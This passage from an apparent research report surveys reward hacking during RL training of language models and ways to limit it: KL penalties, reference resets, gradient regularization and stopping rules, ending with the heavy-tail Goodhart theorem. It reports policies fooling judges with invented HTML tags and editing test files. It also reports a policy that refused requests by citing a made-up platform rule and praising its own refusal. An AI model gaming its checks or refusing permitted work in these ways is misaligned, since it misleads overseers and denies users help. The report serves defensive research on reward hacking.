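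In another set of experiments, the models solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. In some runs, a rule checked the final answer and its format. In others, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and its score from 1 to 5 replaced the rule's check for correctness. The table gives win rates for the instruction task and accuracy on test problems for the mathematics task.

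| Task and policy size | Before RL | RL without a penalty | RL with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Mathematics with a model as judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Mathematics with a model as judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
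| Mathematics with a rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Mathematics with a rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

In the instruction results, the penalty raised the win rate by 4 to 9 points even though every run already had early stopping. This is hard to explain if a penalty acts only as a form of early stopping. One possible reason is that this algorithm takes a single gradient step per batch, so it lacks PPO's limit on each update. A penalty would then be the only thing restraining the policy. The search for a good β may also have favoured the penalty, since each value tried was another chance of a good run. The paper does not directly test either explanation.

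The largest effect was on the mathematics task with a model as judge. Without a penalty, the smaller policy learned to fool the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. Its judge score rose sharply, while its accuracy peaked early. The larger policy did even worse, with its accuracy falling from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a penalty, it reached 55.5%.

The penalty made little difference to the smaller model's accuracy, raising it by 3.5 points. The standard deviation across three random seeds was 3.8 points without the penalty and 1.7 with it. This fits the filter result, that a KL penalty preserves the reference model's mix of rewarded outputs. The larger model answered more than a third of the problems correctly before RL, so staying close to its original behaviour helped. The smaller one answered 3% correctly, so the penalty had little honest behaviour to preserve. Two model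 sizes are too few to establish the pattern, and the paper reports multiple seeds only for the smaller model.

When a rule checked the answer, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and barely changed the larger model's. A rule that compares a number with the correct answer leaves little to exploit, so the penalty mostly hindered learning. Li and colleagues saw a similar drawback in their multiplication environment, where a strong penalty prevented training from reducing hacking.

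### Where it made no visible difference

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied tasks where no program can check the output, so a language model has to judge it. They followed the design of the gold reward model experiments. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold judge and scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models on these scores and used them as the proxy reward for RL. Some of these smaller judges reasoned in writing before giving a score, and others gave only the score.

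All the policies trained against judges that gave only a score ended up hacking them. Most reached the training judge's maximum score of 9, while their score from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, was hacked, though it agreed closely with the gold judge on a fixed test set (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

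The team then tested a KL penalty by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the 14-billion-parameter judge with β at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy hacked at every value, according to the gold judge. In the paper's description, the policies reached high scores from the training judge when β was larger than 0.01. A stronger penalty should hold this score down, so "larger" may be a slip for "smaller". The gold judge result is the same under either reading.

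All these values were probably too small. Keeping the one-in-10,000 exploit at 1% of outputs when honest outputs get no reward takes a β of about 0.22. GRPO as used here also divides by the group's standard deviation, which raises that to more than 0.5 for groups of eight and rewards of only 0 or 1. The judge's scores took many values, so these figures are only rough. But the sweep could easily have stopped short of the values at which a penalty begins to work, so its null result doesn't rule out an effect from a stronger penalty.

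Reward hacking was easier to limit with a KL penalty in the mathematics task. The judge was given the correct answer, so honest work could earn a high score, and the researchers chose the penalty strength by a search. An open-ended writing task has no correct answer to give the judge. If some adversarial style of response scores higher than any honest response, it keeps its reward advantage however good the policy becomes at the task.

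In another part of the same study, the policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving according to the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. But when the researchers read the outputs of one of them, a Llama-3.1-8B policy, they found that it was refusing to answer. It made up a platform rule that forbade the request and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge accepted this even after several changes to its instructions. The same policy also beat the baseline model in about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. The experiments with the KL penalty used a judge without reasoning, and the gold judge did detect a decline there. But a higher gold score can itself result from a hack, so when a penalty appears to help by that measure, the result needs a check by people or by some other method.

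Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested KL penalties on a different kind of exploit. They built 72 simulated environments in which a model proposes a strategy under a set of written regulations and a simulator scores the outcome. In one, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination as cheaply as possible under an airline's ticket rules. For 32 of the environments, the researchers took real regulations and removed later amendments, to test whether RL would rediscover the loopholes that the amendments had closed. Whenever the model found a loophole, the system added a rule against it to the next prompt, so the model had to look for another.

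The researchers tried several changes to training, including a KL penalty, on three of these environments, which concerned insider trading, international corporate tax and bankruptcy. The table gives the fraction of the real amendments whose loopholes the model found, so an effective defence would lower this fraction.

| Environment | β = 0 | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
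| Insider trading | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Corporate tax | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Bankruptcy | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

There is no trend, and the differences are tiny. A change of 0.1 in one environment moves the average by 0.03, the whole difference between the penalized runs and the baseline. Other defences did little better. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.3, which makes the model's outputs less varied, gave the lowest average in the experiment, 0.57.

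This time β was probably large enough to matter. Rewards in these environments ranged from 0 to 2, so at β = 0.5 the formula lets the odds of any one strategy grow by a factor of at most exp(4), or about 55. The exploit that starts at one in 10,000 outputs could reach about 0.5%. That should slow the spread of a rare strategy, but the experiment counted a loophole as found if the model proposed it at any point during the run, however seldom. Across all 32 environments based on real regulations, sampling from the untrained model with the same budget already found the loopholes behind 54% of the amendments, compared with 61% for RL. Even a penalty that kept the model from changing at all would therefore have left most of this score in place. The baseline run also had only ten iterations, so the policy may not have moved far enough for the penalty to have much effect.

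The experiment is informative about whether a model discovers an exploit, but not very informative about how common the exploit becomes. A KL penalty can do little to prevent discovery when the starting model can already produce the exploit. The researchers advise reading their negative results only as evidence that standard regularization was insufficient in their setup.

Experiments on coding models had similar results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, trained models on coding tasks with β set to 0 or 0.02, and the models learned to hack at both values. If an exploit's reward advantage is 1, a β of 0.02 lets its odds grow by a factor of exp(50), so in theory there is no reason to expect any protection at that value. AISI also found that the penalty can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as a record of a hack.

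Keeping a model close to its reference at an earlier stage of training may make later reward hacking worse. In one experiment, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters first learned from fixed preference data through DPO, at three strengths of the KL limit. Each version then went through RL against a group of three small reward models, while the researchers measured its true accuracy on GSM8K. The stronger the limit in the first stage, the more damage reward hacking did in the second. The researchers attributed this to a loss of variety. The strongest limit produced a model whose responses were similar, the reward models disagreed more about them, and RL exploited that disagreement faster. With only three strengths, the ordering could be a coincidence, since three random results fall in a given order one time in six. The experiment is also not evidence against a penalty applied during RL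 itself, but it suggests that staying close to a reference model does not guarantee that the reward model will be accurate.

### Moving the reference model

Because the KL penalty limits how much the policy can learn, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes instead to let the policy move but steer it towards regions where the reward is accurate.

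One way to do this is a reference reset. Training uses an ordinary KL penalty, but after a fixed number of steps the current policy becomes the new reference model, so the penalty drops to zero and the policy is free to move again. Earlier researchers introduced resets for another reason, to stop the penalty from overwhelming the reward late in training.

In theory, resets only weaken the penalty, because an exploit's odds can grow by the same factor again after each one. After i periods, the result is the same as the optimum of a single run with β/i. For the one-in-10,000 exploit at β = 0.22, the frequency at the optimum would be 1% after the first period, about 50% after the second and 99% after the third.

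In the experiments, stronger KL penalties did better than any weaker one. Four models were trained to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, and were scored by how often their summaries beat human-written ones.

| Policy | Before RL | Fixed reference model | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
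| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the team also plotted the gold score against the KL divergence from the original model. No fixed β matched the curve for resets. If resets worked only by weakening the penalty, lowering β when the reward stalled should have had the same effect, but it did not match the curve either. So the path of training affected the result here, which the formula for the optimum does not account for.

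The paper's explanation is that resets change how sharp a peak the policy settles on. In each period, the gradient was large at first and the reward rose quickly. As the gradient shrank after the reward levelled off, the reward became less sensitive to small random changes in the policy's parameters, and the reward model became better at predicting which of the policy's outputs the gold model preferred. The next period then started from a policy that the reward model could judge more accurately. The team therefore found it important to keep training after the reward had stopped rising, when many developers would stop.

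The evidence for this mechanism is a correlation from one small model's training run. Resets also did less well on the instruction task, where they were half a point better than a fixed penalty for the smallest model, half a point worse for the next and 3.6 points worse for the largest. Applying the same idea to DPO did not consistently improve results. The researchers suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

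### The flat-optimum argument

The other proposal drops the KL penalty and penalizes the size of the gradient directly. Training then maximizes

J(φ) − γ · ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where φ stands for the policy's parameters, J is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the new term. This is gradient regularization. It favours flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters barely change the reward, over narrow peaks. Researchers on ordinary supervised learning had already linked flat solutions to better performance on new data.

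An example shows why we might expect this to reduce reward hacking. Suppose a judge gives a wrong answer a high score because of some unusual formatting. If the policy changes the formatting slightly, the score drops sharply, even though the answer means the same thing. The true reward would hardly change between the two answers, so a sudden jump in the proxy reward is a sign that the proxy is wrong about at least one of them.

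According to the paper, penalizing the gradient leads training towards flat maxima, where the policy rarely produces two similar outputs with very different proxy rewards. Every such pair reflects an error in the proxy, so the proxy is inaccurate for a policy that produces many of them.

The last step has an exact form. Say that two outputs are similar if they lie within a distance δ of each other, and assume that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. The true rewards of a similar pair then differ by at most Lδ. Now call the pair sharp if the proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. Reward models turn a difference in reward into a probability of preference using the logistic function σ, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For a sharp pair, the proxy's probability and the true one must differ by at least σ(K) − σ(Lδ). If P is the probability that two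 outputs sampled from the policy form a sharp pair, then

excess loss ≥ 2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

The excess loss is how much worse the proxy predicts preferences than the true reward would. With K = 2 and Lδ = 0.5, the two probabilities are 0.88 and 0.62. If one pair in ten is sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.013 nats. This is small compared with the 0.69 nats lost by guessing randomly on an evenly matched pair, so the bound is more useful for showing that the proxy predicts worse than for showing how much worse.

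The middle step needs much stronger assumptions. The proof assumes that the policy chooses a point in a continuous space by adding Gaussian noise of fixed size to an average choice, and that the slope of the proxy reward never changes abruptly. If the reward is flat around the average choice, a sharp pair can arise only when the noise carries one of the outputs far away. But a language model picks discrete tokens, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. The researchers suggest that distance in the model's internal representation might work as a measure, and rely on their experiments to show that the idea carries over.

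Although the argument shows that many sharp pairs imply an inaccurate proxy, a proxy can also be inaccurate without any sharp pairs. The paper acknowledges that gradient regularization might favour a maximum that is flat but wrong, and could then even cause reward hacking. It reports no instance of this in its experiments.

Some of the coding exploits in this report could be of this kind. A model can edit a test file in many ways that all make the tests pass, so the reward stays at 1 over a wide range of similar outputs, whereas an honest fix can fail because of a single wrong character. The reward is therefore flatter around the exploit than around the honest fix. The assumption about the true reward also fails here, because one of two nearly identical patches can work while the other doesn't. Until someone tests gradient regularization on such an exploit, the results on judges and reward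 models are a poor guide to what it would do.

### Gradient regularization against the KL penalty

Calculating the gradient of ‖∇J‖² exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. The researchers estimate it by computing the ordinary gradient, moving the parameters a small distance ε along it, and computing the gradient again:

[ ∇J(φ + ε∇J(φ)) − ∇J(φ) ] / ε

The method uses the same sampled outputs for both gradients. This is not strictly correct, because the outputs come from the unshifted policy, but new samples turned out to be unnecessary. On eight GPUs, the additional gradient raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the outputs.

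On the tasks from the first table, with the researchers again searching for the best strength of each method, the results were as follows.

| Task and policy size | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with a model as judge, 0.5 billion | 24.2% | 41.0% |
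| Mathematics with a model as judge, 1.5 billion | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics with a rule, 0.5 billion | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics with a rule, 1.5 billion | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Gradient regularization did best in every row. Its advantage was largest where a model acted as judge, but it remained even when a rule checked the answers and the KL penalty brought no benefit. The team also repeated the whole process, including reward model training, for the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction model to get reward models of varying accuracy. Gradient regularization did much better than the other methods when the reward model was weak, but reference resets did slightly better with the most accurate reward model.

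A milder failure appeared in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a harder set of mathematics problems, with a rule checking the answers. Without any regularization, the model improved on questions of all difficulties for the first 250 steps. After that, its accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3%, while its accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth continued to improve, from 15.4% to 16.2%. The researchers regard the drift towards easy questions as a form of reward hacking. That stretches the term, since the model was still earning its reward by solving problems. The changes are also small.

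These are strong results for a method that is easy to add, but they come from its developers, and the policies had at most 3 billion parameters. The experiments measure whether the model does well at the end of training. The results don't include how the hack rate changes over a much longer run, so gradient regularization could be delaying some exploits and preventing others.

### What developers do

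Developers disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty, and the choice often depends on the type of reward. GRPO originally included the penalty. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the technical reports for GLM-4.5, from Zhipu AI, and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, describe RL without it. Developers drop the penalty because it slows training and holds the policy close to a starting model they want to improve on. Moonshot AI kept it in Kimi K2 for stable training. The reports on all three models date from 2025, and practice may have changed since.

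Research groups often leave the penalty out simply because they saw no benefit. Liu, Yu and colleagues set β to zero by default, both when they trained their judges, which had a checkable target, and when they trained policies against those judges. The baseline runs on regulatory loopholes also used β = 0. Where a penalty remains, it may be too weak to affect an exploit. The coding runs in *SimHack* used a coefficient of 0.001. If the code sums the penalty over tokens and leaves the reward on a scale of 0 to 1, that value lets an exploit's odds grow by a factor of up to exp(1,000).

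Results on GSM8K suggest that dropping the KL penalty does little harm when a rule compares an answer with a known solution. Dropping it is riskier with a learned reward model or a language model as judge, where keeping the penalty helped most in the same experiments. Test suites for code fall between the two. Developers tend to group them with rule-based rewards because they are programs, but a model that can edit the tests has as much to exploit as one that can fool a judge.

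## Can training be stopped before an exploit takes over?

A developer who uses no KL penalty, or one too weak to matter, can still limit an exploit by stopping training in time. To do this, the developer needs a measure of the true reward or of the exploit itself, separate from the proxy reward, that shows the problem while the exploit is still uncommon.

### How long an exploit stays visible

Suppose an exploit starts in one in 10,000 outputs and grows until it appears in half of them. The table shows what fraction of that growth period has passed when the exploit reaches each frequency, under the two growth laws from the section on the learning rate. The last column gives the number of outputs someone would have to check for a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once.

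| Exploit frequency | Time passed, multiplicative update | Time passed, exact softmax gradient | Outputs to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 25% | 90% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 50% | 98.9% | 300 |
| 10% | 76% | 99.9% | 29 |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 5 |

Few people will read more than a few hundred outputs at each check, so an exploit becomes visible when it appears in roughly 1% of outputs. Under multiplicative growth, with the exploit's log-odds rising by 0.1 per step, it stays below 1% for 46 steps and takes another 46 to reach half. A developer who checks every 50 steps could miss the whole rise from 1% to half. Under the exact gradient, the exploit spends about 99% of the time before it reaches half below 1%, so a long series of checks that find no exploit is weak evidence that a run is safe.

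A drop in measured quality appears even later. Suppose the developer tests the model on 500 held-out problems and honest attempts succeed half the time. The standard error of the measured accuracy is then about 2.2 points. An exploit that replaces honest attempts lowers accuracy by half the exploit's frequency, so it must reach about 9% of outputs before accuracy falls by two standard errors. Under multiplicative growth, that leaves 23 steps. If the model is also getting better at honest work, the improvement can hide the drop completely.

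Looking for the exploit directly gives more warning, but only if the developer knows what to look for. A script that flags edited test files can check every output in training, and at 256 outputs per step it would catch an exploit that appears in 0.1% of outputs about once every four steps. It would miss any exploit that doesn't involve editing test files.

Late detection is less serious if the developer can go back to an earlier saved version of the model. But by the time the exploit appears in 1% of outputs, its odds have already grown a hundredfold. If training resumes under the same reward from a version saved at that point, the exploit reaches half of outputs in 46 steps, compared with 92 from the start of training.

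### Stopping on the slope of the proxy reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that requires a bound, chosen in advance, on how much the proxy and the true reward disagree. The true reward doesn't have to be measured during training.

A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. It is a point in a space with one dimension for each pair of situation and action. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space, and a policy has a higher expected reward the further its point lies in that direction. The points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never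 randomize.

The proxy and the true reward are two directions in this space, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree. At an angle of zero, they rank all policies identically. The calculation ignores any part of a reward that no policy can affect.

If training always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, it travels in a straight line inside the solid, and the true reward also rises as long as the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is below 90°. Eventually the path hits a face, where the frequency of some action has fallen to zero. It then moves along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy fastest. If this new direction lowers the true reward, overoptimization begins. Each further face can turn the path again, and the proxy reward gained per unit of distance never increases.

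The stopping rule follows from adding two angles. Let φ be the angle between the direction of travel and the proxy, so that the proxy rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. If the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, it lies within φ + θ of the direction of travel. It can't fall while φ + θ is at most 90°, which is the same as requiring cos φ to be at least sin θ. Training should therefore stop when

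(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector and equals the maximum rate. With θ = 10°, training stops when the proxy rises at less than 17% of its maximum rate. With θ = 30° the threshold is 50%, and with θ = 60° it is 87%, so a less trustworthy proxy means an earlier stop.

If θ is an upper bound on the disagreement, the true reward never falls before training stops. If the rate of gain also never increases during training, the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true reward. Setting θ too large only makes training stop sooner than necessary, but if θ is too small, the guarantee fails and the result can be as bad as training without the rule.

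Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, including grids, a cliff walk and randomly generated decision problems with up to 512 states. They drew random pairs of rewards and blended each pair into ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. Without the rule, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented the fall in every case, but stopping early gave up much of the true reward. The table shows the percentage lost, for one of their two ways of varying how hard the policy optimizes.

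| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with random rewards | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

One reason for the losses is that the true reward did not fall in about four-fifths of cases, so stopping early could only lose some of it. Even where it did fall, a linear fit suggests that stopping helped on average only when the fall exceeded about a fifth of the full range of true reward, though the fit explains only 23% of the variation. The rule is also pessimistic by design, because it ends training as soon as any reward within θ of the proxy would start to fall, even if most of the others would still rise.

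In an invented example, a coding model fixes a bug honestly in 20% of attempts, exploits the tests in 0.01% and otherwise fails. The proxy, a reward model, gives 1 for a fix, 1.1 for the exploit and 0 for a failure, while the true reward is 1 for a fix and 0 for anything else. The angle between the two rewards is about 65°, so training stops when the proxy rises at less than 90% of its maximum rate. Steepest ascent increases fixes and exploits together until there are no failures left, at 54% fixes and 46% exploits. After that, the only way to gain proxy reward is to replace fixes with exploits. This raises the proxy at just 8% of the maximum rate, so training stops. Without the stopping rule, the model would end up exploiting every time. But the guarantee covers only the true reward, and the exploit still reaches nearly half of outputs.

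A language model would follow a different path, because its updates favour outputs that are already common. At first, honest fixes would replace failures and the exploit would barely grow. During this stage the proxy would rise at 82% of its maximum rate, which is below the threshold, so the rule would end training at the first update even though the model was improving. The rule uses only the angle between the proxy and the true reward, so it must also allow for the possibility that the true reward is a reward for the exploit alone, which would lie about 55° from the proxy, closer than the actual true reward does.

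The rule is also hard to compute for a language model. Each situation would be a prompt plus all the text written so far, and developers would have to use samples to estimate the distances, which Karwowski and colleagues expect to take a lot of computation and give noisy results. Even in their small environments, they had to approximate the path of steepest ascent. They suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from a limited number of expert judgments. The second method still requires measuring the true reward, though perhaps only occasionally.

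### Stopping on a detector

Developers can also watch the outputs for signs of hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistic that developers could use to decide when to stop training or how to tune its settings. The statistic comes from a reward model, InfoRM, which is trained to keep only the information that helps predict human preferences.

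The method records InfoRM's internal representations of the reference model's responses and computes their average and how much they vary in each direction. It measures how far each response from the policy in training lies from this average, scaled by that variation. If the reference representations follow a bell curve, a standard test gives the probability that a reference response would lie at least that far out. The method counts a response as an outlier if this probability is below a threshold such as 1%, and uses the share of outliers as its signal.

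Miao and colleagues tracked the signal while training four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With ordinary reward models, it stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4 separately labelled responses as hacked if they were, for example, too cautious, off target or repetitive. These responses lay much further from the reference average than normal ones.

The outlier rate has an advantage over KL divergence as a stopping signal, because harmless changes of style can add many nats of KL but should have little effect on a representation that keeps only what matters for preferences. But with a 1% threshold, about 1% of the reference model's own responses count as outliers, which would hide an exploit at 0.1%. An exploit in 1% of responses would raise the count from about 10 to about 20 per 1,000 responses if every instance counted as an outlier. At best, then, the warning comes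 about halfway through the time to takeover under multiplicative growth, and in the last 1% of that time under the exact gradient.

An exploit could also go unnoticed if it resembles normal output. Before RL, the summarization model in the 2019 OpenAI study already copied the article's opening in about a tenth of its summaries, so more copying might not have looked unusual. The outlier signal is also specific to InfoRM. Outliers in a standard reward model's representations did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, so a developer who wants the signal has to train an InfoRM reward model.

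The researchers also compared the outlier distance with KL divergence as a penalty during training. When Llama2-7B was trained with InfoRM as the reward model, GPT-4 preferred the distance-penalized policy in 57% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and the KL-penalized one in 13%. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 30% and 24%. The rest were ties. The researchers think the KL penalty does worse because it constrains the probability of every token, while the distance penalty leaves the wording free. These results support using the distance to measure harmful drift, but they don't show how well stopping on the signal would work.

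*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler signal and is designed for cloud platforms that train models for many customers at once. The platform scores each model on held-out tasks at regular intervals. If the score falls twice in a row, the platform ends the run, keeps the best saved version and gives the processors to another job.

The test of EvalStop used a simulator with 200 jobs, most of them RL runs against a learned reward. In 60% of the RL runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then declined. In the other 40%, it kept rising. The table compares EvalStop with stopping every RL run at a fixed point and with stopping when the training loss levels off. Precision is the share of stopped runs that were hacking, and recall is the share of hacking runs that the method stopped.

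| Method | Precision | Recall | Share of non-hacking runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalStop | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop at 65% of training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The loss was a poor signal for stopping because it levelled off at about the same point in hacking and healthy runs. EvalStop became less accurate as the researchers added noise to the scores. At the highest noise level they tried, its precision was 81%, its recall was 70%, and it stopped 14% of the non-hacking runs.

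These results come entirely from simulated curves. A simulated run counted as hacking if its quality score fell by a set amount, which is what EvalStop is designed to detect, so the test measures how well the method tells a falling curve from a rising one through noise. In real training, the hack share can grow while true quality is still improving, as it did in some of the simulations by Moya and colleagues, leaving no decline to detect. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is a replay on real training records.

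EvalStop is also slow because it waits for two declines. With a check after every 15% of training, a run that peaks at 65% would usually stop at about 90%. On average, the method saved only 9.9% of the planned computing time. Checking every 5% raised this to 24.1%, and checking every 30% cut it to 0.7%. If an exploit takes 46 steps of a 190-step run to grow from 1% to half of outputs, this visible stage lasts about a quarter of the run and includes only one or two checks at the 15% interval. EvalStop would then act after the takeover, and the benefit would come from going back to the saved version.

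### Does more training bring the exploit back?

Even if a run ends with few exploits, the exploit might have been about to spread, depending on how its reward advantage Δ changes during training. Suppose that honest attempts at a task fail half the time throughout training, so that Δ stays at 0.5. If each step raises the exploit's log-odds by 0.1 × Δ, an exploit that starts at one in 10,000 outputs reaches half of them in 184 steps, and stopping at step 100 only postpones this. Now suppose that the model learns the task and its failure rate halves every 20 steps. Δ shrinks at the same rate, so the exploit's odds grow by a factor of only a little over four, however long training lasts, and its share of outputs never gets much above 0.04%.

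The clearest way to tell these cases apart is to keep training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in a coding environment that let the model overwrite the tests. To check whether training on easier problems was only delaying the hack, they extended those runs from 400 steps to 800. They found "only minor differences" in hacking rates and performance on test problems.

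This fits the case in which honest skill removes the exploit's advantage, but the KL penalty in these runs could also explain it, since such a penalty can itself limit how common an exploit becomes. The researchers did not extend their other runs because of their budget, so the result doesn't show whether harder problems would behave the same way. In the puzzle experiments described earlier, continued training did change the outcome, so a flat hack rate in one short run is poor evidence that a longer run would be safe. If a developer plans to stop at a fixed step, it would be worth extending a few runs well beyond that point to see whether hacking would increase without the stop.

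### What stopping gives up

Stopping training ends legitimate learning along with the exploit's growth, and how much legitimate learning is lost depends on which happens first. For example, on the two bugs used earlier, where fixes and exploits earn the same reward, stopping after 46 steps of multiplicative updates gives the same policy as a KL penalty with β of about 0.22.

| | Easier bug: honest fix | Harder bug: honest fix | Harder bug: exploit |
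|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Stop after 46 steps | 96% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Stop after 92 steps | 99.9% | 5% | 48% |

Stopping at 46 steps loses little useful learning here, because the model has already learned almost everything it can on the easier bug and the next 46 steps would mostly teach it to exploit the harder one. Stopping then would lose much more if the harder bug had no exploit, since training could continue until the model fixed it reliably. A developer who can identify the problems on which exploits are appearing could remove those problems and continue training on the rest, instead of stopping the whole run.

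A stopping signal can also be used to pause the run and fix the problem instead of ending training. Karwowski and colleagues suggest starting with a rough estimate of the true reward and using their stopping rule to decide when the uncertainty matters enough to collect more information and refine the estimate. For a coding model, this could mean pausing when the first edited test files appear, making the files read-only, and resuming from a version saved before the exploit began to grow.

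## Why can a KL limit fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed?

Stopping a run at a chosen KL divergence and penalizing divergence during training both rely on a small divergence keeping the effect of reward errors small. This holds for a pass-or-fail reward, because an exploit can earn at most 1. But the penalty coefficient β needed to suppress an exploit is proportional to the exploit's reward advantage Δ, and a learned reward model usually has no maximum score. If the probability of a score falls slowly enough as the score increases, no value of β is large enough. A policy can then earn an extremely high proxy reward while diverging very little from the reference model.

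Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They named the failure after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Heavy and light tails

The researchers write the proxy reward of an output as

U = V + X

where V is the true reward, which they call utility, and X is the error. Sampling outputs from the reference model gives a distribution for each of these quantities. The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. X has a heavy tail if, for every a > 0,

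e^(ax) · Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. A bell curve is light-tailed, and a value ten standard deviations above its mean practically never occurs. When the tail is heavy, a few samples can be far larger than all the others put together.

This section's running example is a Pareto distribution with Pr(X > t) = 1/t² for t ≥ 1. Its mean is 2, but one sample in 100 exceeds 10 and one in a million exceeds 1,000.

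### A high reward for almost no divergence

Theorem 1 says that for any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean, and for any M and ε > 0, there is a distribution P with

mean of P > M and KL(P‖Q) < ε

A distribution can be as close to Q as we like and still have as high a mean as we like. The proof constructs one from a number c and a threshold t larger than c. It scales up the probability of all values above t by a common factor, so that their total probability is c/t, and scales down everything else to compensate.

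The values above t average more than t, so they contribute more than (c/t) · t = c to the new mean. The other values still have a total probability close to 1, so they contribute about as much as before. The mean therefore rises by at least about c, however large t is.

Writing q for the original probability of exceeding t, the divergence is

KL = (c/t) · ln[ (c/t) / q ] + (1 − c/t) · ln[ (1 − c/t) / (1 − q) ]

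As t grows, the second term goes to zero because both probabilities in it approach 1. The first term is at most (c/t) · ln(1/q). Because the tail is heavy, for any a > 0, q exceeds e^(−at) once t is large enough, so ln(1/q) is less than at and the first term is less than ca. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero.

The table applies this construction to the Pareto example with c = 10.

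| Threshold t | Outputs above t, before | Outputs above t, after | Rise in mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 19.8 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 20 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 |

The rise is about 20 rather than 10 because Pareto values above t average 2t. In each successive row, the policy gets the same reward from rarer, more extreme outputs, and the divergence shrinks because the policy has to produce them less often.

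Raising β doesn't help. At β = 100, the policy in the last row has a gain of 20 and a penalty of 0.015. Choosing c = 10,000 and t = one billion gives a gain of 20,000 and a penalty of 0.03. The penalized objective has no maximum at any β. Correspondingly, the normalizing constant Z in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite, because exp(r/β) grows faster than the Pareto probabilities shrink.

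### What a light tail changes

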